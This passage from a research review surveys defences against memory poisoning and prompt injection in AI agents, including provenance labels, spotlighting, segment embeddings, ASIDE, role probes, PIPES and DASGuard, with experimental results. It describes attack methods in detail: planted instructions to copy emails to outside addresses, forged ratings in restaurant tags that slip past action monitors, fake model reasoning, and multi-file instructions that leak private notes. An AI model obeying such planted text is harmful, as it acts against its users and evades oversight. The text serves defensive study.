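Missing labels reduce how much useful work gets done but don't weaken security, because PPMF treats them as "unknown". False labels that grant permission let more attacks through, roughly in proportion to the number of false labels. Changing a source to "user history" did no harm here because all the risky actions required confirmation, though it would matter for navigation.

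Xu and colleagues recommend logs that software can add to but not alter, and signed records of what the user confirmed. Such protection seems rare. *From Agent Traces to Trust* reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering. PPMF offers no protection if an attacker tricks the real user into confirming something.

### What it costs to distrust outside memories

A real supplier may email new bank details, but an agent that distrusts everything from outside can't simply use them. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured the downside of this caution with six models. Each run simulated 60 sessions of office work for 20 invented companies. The user stated 20 details directly, 15 legitimate details arrived only in outside documents, and an attacker planted 30 items in other documents. Some planted items were instructions to copy material to an outside address,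 some contradicted the user, and some supplied a detail the user had never given.

Motwani compared three conditions. In the first, memories had no labels. In the second, labels showed the model where each memory came from and whether it was trusted, but the software enforced nothing. In the third, the software also kept trusted and untrusted memories apart and asked the user before an untrusted value could affect an action. The simulated user approved a bad request one time in ten. In separate runs with no attacker, Motwani measured useful work as the share of requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

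| Model | Successful attacks: no labels / labels shown / enforced | Completed without the user: no labels / labels shown / enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% / 67% / 5% | 100% / 93% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 75% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% / 1% / 0% | 95% / 82% / 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% / 15% / 0% | 98% / 90% / 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 70% / 86% |
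| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 1% / 0% | 89% / 75% / 86% |

When only untrusted memories were available, visible labels were nearly enough to keep four of the models from acting on them. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never did so in 566 cases, and Llama did so in 2 of 349. But a company that relies on labels alone depends on how its current model treats them, which an update could change.

Planted items that filled a gap succeeded most often against most of the undefended models, with an 86% success rate against Sonnet. They are also the hardest for an action-level monitor to catch, because the action matches the request and only the value's origin is suspicious.

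All six models reached 86% under enforcement because of how Motwani built the workload. Each of the 15 legitimate outside details required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it. Each run without an attacker had 105 requests, so about 14% of them required an exchange. The software then stored the detail as the user's own statement and didn't ask again. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on, not how often it uses them. Careful models asked the user themselves, whereas Llama proposed the untrusted value and the software asked, which made Llama dependent on the user's attention. If the user approved half of the bad requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time.

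Labels without enforcement hurt the careful models more because of label creep. Every five sessions, the software merged memories on the same topic and gave the result the lowest trust level among them. A user's answer could merge with an untrusted note, become untrusted and expire after 20 sessions. The agent then asked for the same detail again, and 55 of Sonnet's 130 questions were repeats. The enforced version avoided this by never merging memories across trust levels. Motwani also cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which giving each merged memory the most restrictive label of its sources cut task success to about 5%.

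Results could be worse in real use. The simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real user might read the attacker's account number back from the same email. The planted texts were also fixed templates, so an attacker who adapted to the labels might do better in the unenforced conditions.

### Memories that leave no entry in the log

PPMF and Motwani's software attach a source to each memory when the agent saves it. It would take less work to leave memory unchanged and look for suspicious patterns in the log of tool calls. Leong (2026) tested this idea in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* and rejected it.

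Retrieval observability is whether reading from memory produces an entry in the log of tool calls. In some agents, the model calls a memory tool, which the software logs like any other call. In others, the software searches memory itself and inserts the results into the context, so the log has no entry for the read.

In Leong's attacks, a document leads the agent to save a rule that it should copy an outside address on emails, and the agent follows the rule in a later session. If the agent can get the address only through a logged memory tool, it has to read memory before it sends the email, as it did in all 289 successful attacks in the main comparison. This pattern disappeared when the software inserted memories automatically. With GPT-4.1, the detector flagged all 39 successful attacks that used a memory tool and none of the 57 that used automatic insertion.

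The detector failed even where it could detect the memory reads, because harmless sessions can also involve reading memory before sending a message. For example, an agent might look up a colleague's address and then write to them. Across 13 models, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions triggered an alarm. If one session in a hundred were an attack, fewer than four alarms in a hundred would be real. Adding a check for outside recipients didn't solve the problem. That check alone flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses in the test, and the two checks together still flagged 45%. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, but Leong withdrew the recommendation.

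The log also records that a read took place but not what it returned. One experiment put the attacker's rule in the agent's context, not in its memory. The agent read from memory in 15 of 108 sessions. Ten reads returned only irrelevant facts, in four the agent looked for entries that didn't exist, and in the last the agent had itself just saved the rule. A detector that counts reads would treat all 15 as evidence that the rule came from memory.

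Leong points out that common monitoring standards already let software log automatic retrieval as a separate event. This would make the reads visible, but distinguishing a colleague's address from an attacker's would still require logging the origin of each memory.

### Corrupted experience

Some agents also save lessons, called experiences, from earlier tasks and use them to guide new ones. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) describes an agent whose memory contains an unverified statement that routine cleanup means clearing the whole workspace. The agent turns this statement into an experience. When the user later asks it to remove temporary files and keep the project files, it deletes both.

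The same advice would be harmless in a workspace that the user wanted to empty. ExpGuard therefore estimates the risk of each experience for the task at hand instead of giving it a fixed trust level. To create training data, Chen and colleagues restore a task to the moment before the agent uses an experience and run it twice, once with the original text and once with its instructions neutralised. They label the experience as an attack risk if the attack succeeds only with the original, and as a risk to the task if the agent completes the user's task only with the neutralised version.

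A neural network learns to predict both risks from a provenance graph, which links an experience to the actions, observations and files it came from and to the current task. When the agent retrieves an experience, ExpGuard takes the larger of the two predictions. If that prediction reaches a threshold, a language model rewrites the experience and the network assesses the new version. ExpGuard withholds the experience if repeated repairs fail.

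When its threshold was set to flag 10% of harmless experiences, ExpGuard detected between 69.2% and 75.8% of the risky ones. In one test of the whole system, successful attacks fell from 53.8% to 10.9% and completed tasks rose from 33.1% to 69.5%. Across nine combinations of attack and test suite, between 8.8% and 26.5% of attacks still succeeded, so the system does not provide a guarantee like PPMF's.

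Provenance improved detection modestly. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the links in the graph, the area under the precision–recall curve, a standard measure of detection quality, fell from 0.714 to 0.665 on one suite, with similar drops on two others. Much of the predictive power evidently comes from the texts and other features, which the shuffling left in place.

ExpGuard added an average of 9.7 seconds and about 1,600 tokens to each task. Its results depended heavily on the threshold. At zero, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 11% to 13% of tasks because it could not use any experience. At 0.99, between 57% and 69% of attacks succeeded. Thresholds below 0.1 gave the best results. ExpGuard intervenes only when the agent explicitly retrieves an experience, so it misses memories that the software inserts by another route.

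### Errors the agent writes itself

A memory can fill with false claims even if nobody attacks it. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a store of ten records about a figure for an invented company. In the main experiment, nine records contained the same wrong figure. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight records at random, asked the model for the figure and added its answer to the store, without ever deleting anything.

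Most runs ended with a store that was either mostly true or mostly false. Only 3.6% of 220 runs finished with a false share between about 31% and 51%, compared with the 20.6% expected if outcomes were spread evenly. Depending on the model, between 68% and 100% of runs ended with a majority of false records. Two runs with the same model diverged early, although seven of the first eight records were false in both. In one, the model still gave the true figure and went on to write it 148 times out of 150. In the other, it repeated the false figure and wrote it 146 times.

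The agent wrote all these later errors in good faith, so there was no hostile source to label. Chen and colleagues found that marking the origin of records changed the outcome only if the marks correlated with whether the records were true. "Written by the agent" was not a useful warning, because the agent's own records were about as accurate as the records it had read allowed. A rule that admitted new records only if they agreed with the majority made things worse. Once most of the store was false, the rule rejected corrections, and the share of false records rose to about 99% with every model.

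Adding verified records helped, especially early. When 15 of the 150 additions were true records, the store ended mostly false in 20% of runs if those records came first, 33% if they were spread evenly and 40% if they came last, compared with 47% without them.

These figures depend on the artificial setting. Of the stores that began mostly true, 53% ended mostly false when the software picked records at random, compared with 3% when it ranked them by similarity. Models also resist errors better when they know the subject. In tests that used real capital cities and gave models only false records to read, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the places they knew least about and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

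### Repairing a contaminated memory

Records of where a memory came from are most useful when someone discovers that a source was bad. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items that the agents had saved stayed in memory, because the agents' notes didn't say which document they came from. The software found and removed all of them when the notes were labeled. The same records let an investigator trace an action to a document from an earlier session.

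Motwani didn't measure how many good memories the software deleted along with the bad ones. The labels covered whole sessions, so the software would also remove a legitimate fact that the agent had noted in the same session as a planted document. *MemSecBench* suggests that preserving harmless memories is harder than removing malicious ones. Repairs removed the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%.

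Finding bad memories by their content works poorly, because a plausible false claim looks like any other memory. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, compared seven repair procedures on its developers' own benchmark. Deleting everything from an untrusted source did best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Detectors that searched the text for signs of an attack scored 0.036, about the same as doing nothing. Every automatic procedure failed when a malicious instruction was part of an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source, because deleting the memory would also delete the true fact it contained. *memorywire* sets such memories aside for a person to review.

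Memory poisoning is harder to repair the longer it is left. *MemAudit* (2026) looks for poisoned memories after the fact by estimating how memories influence the agent's behaviour and checking for entries that don't fit with the rest. This works while the poisoned memories are few and isolated. As they accumulate, they start to support one another and look like an alternative version of the truth, so removing a few changes little.

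Deleting corrupted memories also leaves the agent without an answer. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had to name a new button on a web page. Its memory contained a corrupted observation in which the button read "Add to Private Task", along with a factual statement based on that observation and a short answer based on the statement. Methods that only deleted these three memories didn't recover the correct label, "Attach to Private Task". The paper's method follows the dependencies between memories, deletes all three, replays the affected steps and writes correct replacements. It leaves the harmless memories in place.

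A repair tool that follows such links still has to decide which conclusions to discard. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes what influenced a conclusion from what supports it. If the agent first learned of the supplier's bankruptcy from a web page and later read a court notice confirming it, the tool should keep the belief even if the page is withdrawn. It can do so only if the memory's record also lists the notice.

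## Marking origin inside the model

An agent's software can correctly record that a sentence came from a web page, but the model may still act on the sentence as if the user had written it. Motwani's software was meant to prevent this by showing the model a written label beside each memory. Developers can also alter the untrusted text, or change the model so that text from different sources enters it in different forms.

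Most models already receive one signal of origin. Agent software puts role tags around each part of the context to mark it as the developer's instructions, the user's words, the model's own output or a tool's result. Developers train models to follow the user and to treat tool results only as information.

But the tags appear only at the edges of a passage. Each token starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) points out that an ordinary model uses the same embedding for a token whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. The model's later layers have to infer the source from the surrounding text.

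### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tried to make the source obvious throughout a passage without retraining the model. Their method, developed at Microsoft, has three versions:

- Delimiting puts chosen symbols before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, as in "the^meeting^is^on^Friday".
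- Encoding rewrites the text in a standard code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 documents containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half, from around 60%. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0%. Datamarking did not make the model worse at four standard language tasks, but encoding did, because GPT-3.5-Turbo made decoding mistakes. The stronger GPT-4 mostly decoded the text correctly.

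An attacker who learns which delimiters the software uses can include them in the planted text, so Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters. For datamarking, they suggest using a new random marker for every request. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N<sup>k</sup>* chance of guessing it.

"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" compares prompt injection to a weakness in early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as callers' voices. Some callers learned to imitate the tones and made free long-distance calls. Phone companies solved this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, but spotlighting leaves instructions and data in the same channel.

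Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes tests on Google's models, says the method worked mainly because the inserted marks changed how the model split the planted instruction into tokens, which made the model less likely to act on it. If so, spotlighting works more by garbling the attack than by informing the model about the source.

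### Segment embeddings

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add the signal to every token inside the model. They divide text into four kinds: system instructions, user instructions, outside data and the model's output. Each kind has its own learned list of numbers, called a segment embedding. If *x* is a token and *h* is the kind of text it belongs to, the model receives

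*e*<sub>token</sub>(*x*) + *e*<sub>segment</sub>(*h*)

The software sets *h*, so an attacker can't change it by writing something in a web page. The model learns the segment embeddings during fine-tuning, which is further training on example tasks.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on ordinary tasks and then planted instructions to print a particular word. On average, the attacks succeeded 49% of the time when delimiters marked the data and 34% with segment embeddings. When the training also included examples of attacks, new kinds of attack succeeded 17% of the time with delimiters and 10% with segment embeddings. The quality of the model's ordinary answers barely changed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

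Later tests of segment embeddings had mixed results, and some showed almost no benefit. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the method with a second set of learned values, so the signal can vary from token to token within the same kind of text.

### ASIDE

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed change instead of a learned one. The model looks up instruction tokens as usual, but rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and changes every pair as follows:

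(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

The same word therefore has different representations in instructions and in data. The rotation adds no trainable parameters, so developers can apply it to an existing model and then fine-tune the model to use it. Zverev and colleagues did this fine-tuning on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks.

The separation test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. Across six models, ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with the same models fine-tuned with delimiters and a written explanation. The models' usefulness changed little.

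ASIDE also reduced successful attacks, by amounts that varied with the test.

| Test of planted instructions | Delimiters | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, first set of attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, second set of attacks | 45% | 36% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. On the first StruQ set, ASIDE cut the rate from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. In the same comparison, segment embeddings were at most one or two points better than delimiters on average.

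Zverev and colleagues looked for the reason inside Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. The classifier was perfect at the first layer with both segment embeddings and ASIDE. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about the level of an ordinary model with segment embeddings but stayed higher with ASIDE. They also removed the rotation from the planted instruction alone, and the model followed it almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the rotation itself, rather than a side effect of training, made the model more resistant.

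### Repeating the signal at every layer

If the signal fades as text passes through the model, developers can add it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, give every layer its own small table of learned signals. Let *x<sub>ij</sub>* be the representation of token *i* as it enters layer *j*, and let *k<sub>i</sub>* be the token's level of privilege. The layer then works with

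*x*′<sub>*ij*</sub> = *x<sub>ij</sub>* + *S<sub>j</sub>*[*k<sub>i</sub>*]

where *S<sub>j</sub>* is the table for that layer. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the tables add about 400,000 more.

Kariyappa and Suh first trained their models to follow instructions, then trained them on examples in which the data contained a competing instruction. In one version of the second stage, each example paired a correct answer with an answer to the competing instruction, and the model learned to prefer the correct one.

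After this training, simple handwritten attacks almost never succeeded, whether the signal came from delimiters, segment embeddings or the new tables. Kariyappa and Suh therefore used a much stronger attack, which uses full access to the model to search for a 100-token string that gets the model to follow the planted instruction.

| Model | Attack success, delimiters | Attack success, segment embeddings | Attack success, signal at every layer |
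|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

The repeated signal did best with all three models and in a version with a different second stage. But the planted instruction was only to print one word, and Kariyappa and Suh state that the method has no formal guarantee. Their tests, like those of Wu and colleagues and Zverev and colleagues, used small models in single exchanges rather than agents that call tools over many steps.

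### Role confusion

Attack tests show whether a model followed a planted instruction, but not whether it mistook the instruction for the user's. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, developed a way to measure such mistakes. They wrapped each of 250 passages of ordinary web text in five kinds of role tag in turn: system, user, reasoning, answer and tool. They then trained a classifier, called a role probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal representation of each token. The words were the same under every tag, so the probe could learn only the difference the tags made.

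For each token in a new text, the probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness". They applied the probes to 200 real conversations with four open models, after relabelling everything as tool output. The users' messages still had an average Userness of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, when it should have dropped to near zero if the models relied on the tags. The probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. The models' representations depended much more on how the text sounded than on the tag around it.

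A plain statement in the text about who wrote it can also raise Userness. In the one model that Ye and colleagues tested for position, text near the start of the context registered as system instructions whatever its tag. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, had already found that fine-tuned models often identify roles by the type of task and by how close the text is to the beginning. They propose changing the position numbers that a model attaches to tokens to make the boundary between roles easier to learn. An attacker who writes a web page controls its style and its statements about authorship, but not the tags that the software adds.

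Ye and colleagues then tested whether the assigned role predicts attack success. They placed the same harmful command in web pages, using 212 different framing texts around it, and asked an agent running gpt-oss-20b to summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success when they accounted for the role that the framing claimed.

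The command never changed, so its wording cannot explain the difference. The framing could have affected the agent in other ways, for example by making the command look like a quotation.

In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues tested text that argued for a harmful request while imitating a model's private reasoning. It succeeded 61% of the time on average across six models. When they had the same argument rewritten in ordinary prose, the rate fell to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the probability that the probe assigned to the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%.

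Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar attacks mainly by recognising them, rather than by tracking who wrote what. This would explain why a model can do well on a fixed set of attacks and still fail against a new one.

### Recognising an attack and resisting it

An overseer with access to a model's internals could use role probes to warn of attacks. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared an adapted role probe with four other internal signals on two newer models, using 2,000 attacks for each model and 1,000 harmless prompts. Each score below is the chance that a random attack gets a higher reading than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

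| Signal | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe: resemblance to system instructions | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker: attention drawn away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield: presence of a planted instruction | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

PIShield, which is trained to detect planted instructions, was better at picking out failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious attack is easy for the model to both recognise and reject. A high reading may therefore mean that the model recognised the attack, not that it obeyed. The role probe and Attention Tracker were better at picking out successful attacks, but the role probe still ranked about one pair in five the wrong way round.

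Recognising a planted instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it, either. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 agent steps in which an internal probe had correctly detected a planted instruction. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

### A tendency, not a rule

Pant and colleagues give a mathematical reason not to rely on a model's own sense of origin. Let *P* and *Q* be the distributions of its internal representations for trusted and untrusted text. Their total variation distance, TV(*P*, *Q*), is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If both kinds of text are equally common, even the best possible classifier makes errors at the rate

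½(1 − TV(*P*, *Q*))

With a distance of 0.9, for example, it would be wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions overlap in the deeper layers, so the theorem doesn't establish how large the error is in a real model.

They regard ASIDE as an exception, because an attacker's text can't undo the rotation. But a model can represent the source of a passage correctly and still follow an instruction in it. The StruQ attacks succeeded against ASIDE models 28% to 36% of the time, even though the rotation marked every data token. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) concludes that agents also need provenance labels and checks outside the model. A rule in Fides or CaMeL blocks a forbidden call regardless of how the model represents the source.

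The marks are also too coarse for some forms of belief corruption. ASIDE distinguishes only instructions from data, and both the real sender field of an email and the forged one in its body are data. The rotation therefore doesn't help the model spot the forged email from Alice. Wu and colleagues note that developers could define more kinds of text, but the software would then have to label each field correctly. A role probe also wouldn't flag a false claim that doesn't imitate a role, such as the one about the supplier's bankruptcy.

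Role probes provide evidence of what the model took the source to be, which the software's own records lack. Ye and colleagues suggest comparing the probe's result with those records before the model replies. If the software recorded a passage as tool output and the probe gives it a high Userness, the overseer has a reason to hold the next action for review. However, this check could often flag harmless text. The relabelled messages that scored 76% to 88% came from ordinary conversations, so a harmless web page that quotes people's questions might score just as high.

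## Screening claims before the agent accepts them

By the time an agent proposes a tool call, a false belief may already make the call look reasonable. An overseer can instead check each tool result before the planning model reads it. Signals inside the model, such as role probes, are unavailable for this check because they appear only after the model has read the text.

### A false rating in a restaurant's tags

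Kariyappa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The delivery platform lists Honest Bowl with a rating of 4.5 and Attacker Noodles with 3.9. The platform supplies the ratings, but each restaurant writes its own tags.

The owner of Attacker Noodles could use the tags to tell the agent to ignore the other restaurants. An action-level monitor would block the resulting order, because the command is visible and didn't come from the user. But the owner could also write in the tags that the platform rating is now 4.9. The agent believes this and orders from Attacker Noodles. The monitor approves the order because it seems to match the user's request for the highest-rated restaurant.

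Kariyappa and colleagues call this a state-corruption attack, because the attacker changes the agent's picture of its environment and leaves its task alone. In their notation, the attacker controls one component *f* of the observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and replaces its contents with a payload *p*:

*õ<sub>t</sub>* = *o<sub>t</sub>*[*f* ← *p*]

The user's request, the agent's instructions and the rest of the observation stay the same.

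The tag would be a problem even if the figure were correct, because a restaurant has no authority over platform ratings. Kariyappa and colleagues call this provenance overreach. Software can detect it without access to the true rating, but the same check wouldn't catch a restaurant that tags its hottest dish "mild", because tags are supposed to describe the food.

### How PIPES screens a tool result

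PIPES, the defence that Kariyappa and colleagues propose, has three steps.

1. Ordinary software splits the tool result into units, each from a single source. A unit may be one field, one email, one product review or one region of a web page.
2. A language model checks all the units in a single call. It flags a unit if the content isn't the kind of information that belongs there, or if it contradicts information from a more trusted source.
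3. The software deals with the flagged units. It can remove them, add a warning, block the whole result or ask a person. In the experiments it removed each flagged unit completely, since rewriting one could introduce unsupported content.

The screen does not flag text just because its source is untrusted. A customer's review stays in the context if it reads like a product review and doesn't contradict anything more authoritative. This avoids label creep, but later steps get no warning about text that passes the screen.

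If a tool always returns the same fields, the developer can write the expectations in advance. Each free-text field gets a contract that specifies what the field should contain and who controls it. Ordinary code checks the format of numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list, and the screening model treats these values as trusted reference data. In the restaurant list, the numerical rating is reference data, so a tag that contradicts it fails both checks. Because the code checks only the format, a false number in the right format would also become reference data. Kariyappa and colleagues expect tool developers to publish these contracts, but for their tests they generated them from the tools' documentation and harmless example values.

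For open text such as emails and web pages, PIPES also gives the screening model the recent steps of the task. A fixed contract would be too broad to help, because an email can be about almost anything. If the agent opened the inbox to find a verification code from GitHub, the model can check for a short code and for GitHub as the sender. The genuine email passes both checks, and an attacker's email in the same inbox fails both.

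The software takes the sender's identity from the email application, not from the text of the message. This separation matters because data posing as trusted metadata can get past defences that stop nearly all planted instructions, as Choi and colleagues found.

### PIPES and an action-level monitor on the same attacks

Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on two suites. VitaBench simulates food delivery, in-store services and travel booking but includes no attacks, so they created 135 by taking ordinary runs and choosing a harmful change to an action the agent was about to take, such as a larger quantity, a later date or a different address. Another 60 attacks came from AgentDyn and covered shopping, GitHub and daily life.

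The agents ran on Gemma 4 31B or GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemma also served as the attacker, the monitor and the screening model. The attacker wrote new attacks for each defence and had ten attempts at each case. After every failure, it received the agent's reasoning and tool calls, along with the reasoning and verdict of any defence. Against PIPES, it could also see the field contracts.

There were five configurations:

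- no defence
- an action-level monitor that compares each proposed call with the user's request and the recent history
- PromptArmor, which removes text it recognises as a prompt injection from tool results
- DRIFT, which also removes injected text and then checks each call against a plan with minimal permissions
- PIPES

The next table gives the attack success rate in each setting for three of them.

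| Setting | Attacks | Gemma: no defence | Gemma: monitor | Gemma: PIPES | Luna: no defence | Luna: monitor | Luna: PIPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench, delivery | 69 | 84.1% | 29.0% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 20.3% | 2.9% |
| VitaBench, in-store | 38 | 94.7% | 36.8% | 0% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 0% |
| VitaBench, travel | 28 | 89.3% | 50.0% | 7.1% | 39.3% | 32.1% | 3.6% |
| AgentDyn, shopping | 20 | 60.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
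| AgentDyn, GitHub | 20 | 85.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, daily life | 20 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 0% |

PIPES reduced average attack success across the six settings from 84.7% to 2.3% with Gemma and from 21.6% to 1.1% with Luna. The table gives each suite's averages for all five configurations, with attack success first in each cell and utility second.

| Defence | Gemma, VitaBench | Gemma, AgentDyn | Luna, VitaBench | Luna, AgentDyn |
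|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% / 84.5% | 80.0% / 96.7% | 36.5% / 78.0% | 6.7% / 90.0% |
| Monitor | 38.6% / 84.9% | 3.3% / 80.0% | 28.0% / 77.4% | 1.7% / 75.0% |
| PromptArmor | 19.1% / 85.8% | 48.3% / 96.7% | 14.8% / 78.8% | 6.7% / 88.3% |
| DRIFT | 17.9% / 84.4% | 5.0% / 81.7% | 14.1% / 79.0% | 0% / 80.0% |
| PIPES | 2.8% / 85.0% | 1.7% / 100% | 2.2% / 79.7% | 0% / 93.3% |

On VitaBench with Gemma, 48 of the 135 attacks succeeded against the monitor and 3 against PIPES. With Luna, 35 succeeded against the monitor, only a little better than the 48 that succeeded with no defence, and 3 succeeded against PIPES. Utility hardly changed under either defence.

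On AgentDyn, the monitor and PIPES were about equally secure. With Gemma, two of 60 attacks succeeded against the monitor and one against PIPES. But the monitor blocked more useful work. It reduced Gemma's completion rate from 95% without a defence to 70% in both shopping and GitHub. With PIPES, Gemma completed every task in all three settings. The small gains over no defence are probably due to chance, since each setting had only 20 tasks.

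The suites probably differ because the attackers had different goals. AgentDyn pairs each user task with a fixed attack goal that need not resemble the task, so a monitor can often detect that the user didn't ask for the attacker's action. The VitaBench attacks changed details of actions the user did want, so an order for the wrong restaurant or quantity still looks like the one the user requested.

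### How much of the gap comes from provenance

These results are good evidence that screening claims on arrival can stop attacks that an action-level monitor misses. They are weaker evidence that the provenance check itself helped, because PIPES also had descriptions of what each field should contain and acted earlier in the loop than the monitor. Kariyappa and colleagues don't report a test with the provenance check switched off.

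PromptArmor is a partial comparison because it also screens tool results with Gemma but has no field contracts. On VitaBench with Gemma as the agent, its attack success rate was 19.1%, about halfway between those of the monitor and PIPES. Some of the gap between those two may therefore come from checking data when it arrives, regardless of how it is checked. But PromptArmor did far worse than the monitor on AgentDyn, so checking early isn't always better.

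The reasons PIPES gave for its flags suggest that checking content against expectations mattered more than checking it against more trusted sources. With fixed fields, PIPES flagged attacks almost entirely because the content didn't belong in the field. With open text, attacks more often failed both checks. A conflict with a more trusted source was rarely the only reason in either case. PIPES had its largest advantage on VitaBench, which has only fixed fields, so that advantage came mostly from expectations about content. Those expectations partly depend on provenance, however. A developer who writes that tags may describe only the restaurant's own food is relying on knowing that the restaurant writes the tags.

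Kariyappa and colleagues also built the VitaBench attacks in a way that favoured PIPES. They discarded any case in which an ordinary value permitted by the field's contract could reasonably have led to the attacker's goal, so an attacker generally had to exceed the contract to succeed. This is a fair way to test state corruption, but it leaves out lies that stay within the contract, like the "mild" tag.

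A stronger monitor might also have done better. This one was a mid-sized model without the field contracts, and monitors that check what evidence supports an action might catch more attacks. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap on VitaBench, which was 45 attacks out of 135 with Gemma.

Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, removed source labels from a defence to test how much the labels contributed. Their attacks spread an instruction over several files. For example, a project note says that release reports need a diagnostic block, and a settings file later defines that block as text from the user's private notes. When the user asks for a release report, the agent copies the private text into a shared document. Their defence, DASGuard, looks for text of this kind in sensitive files, traces it to its source and removes it unless a trusted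 source authorised it.

| Defence, with GPT-5.4 as the agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 95.5% |
| ClawKeeper, a monitor for agent actions | 94.3% |
| MELON, which tests whether tool content changed the action | 92.6% |
| CaMeL, adapted to this setting | 74.3% |
| DASGuard | 15.8% |
| DASGuard without source labels | 92.7% |

Removing the labels eliminated almost all of DASGuard's protection, whereas removing its memory of earlier steps raised attack success only to 20.1%. A large drop in protection was likely because DASGuard cleans up suspicious text only if the source isn't trusted. The experiment tested planted instructions, not false facts, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence. DASGuard wrongly flagged 13% of harmless cases.

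Motwani's memory experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of labels on the use of false facts, because one condition showed each model where its memories came from without enforcing any restrictions. In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted memory in view and used one of them, it used the trusted one. Models ignored the labels only when they had no trusted memory to use instead. The labels also affected drafts less than actions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never acted on an untrusted memory alone, but it used one in 74 of 156 drafts.

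Other studies differ on how much labels help on their own. Motwani cites work by Zhan and colleagues in which labels in the prompt cut unauthorised actions from about half of cases to a few percent across seven models. In a smaller study by Kwon, naming the source or marking it "unverified" gave little or unreliable protection.

### Known sources and false claims

PIPES doesn't judge whether a claim is true, so it passes a false claim that fits where it appears, comes from the expected source and doesn't conflict with anything more trusted. If the agent fetches a business news page to learn about a supplier, a false report of the supplier's bankruptcy meets all three conditions.

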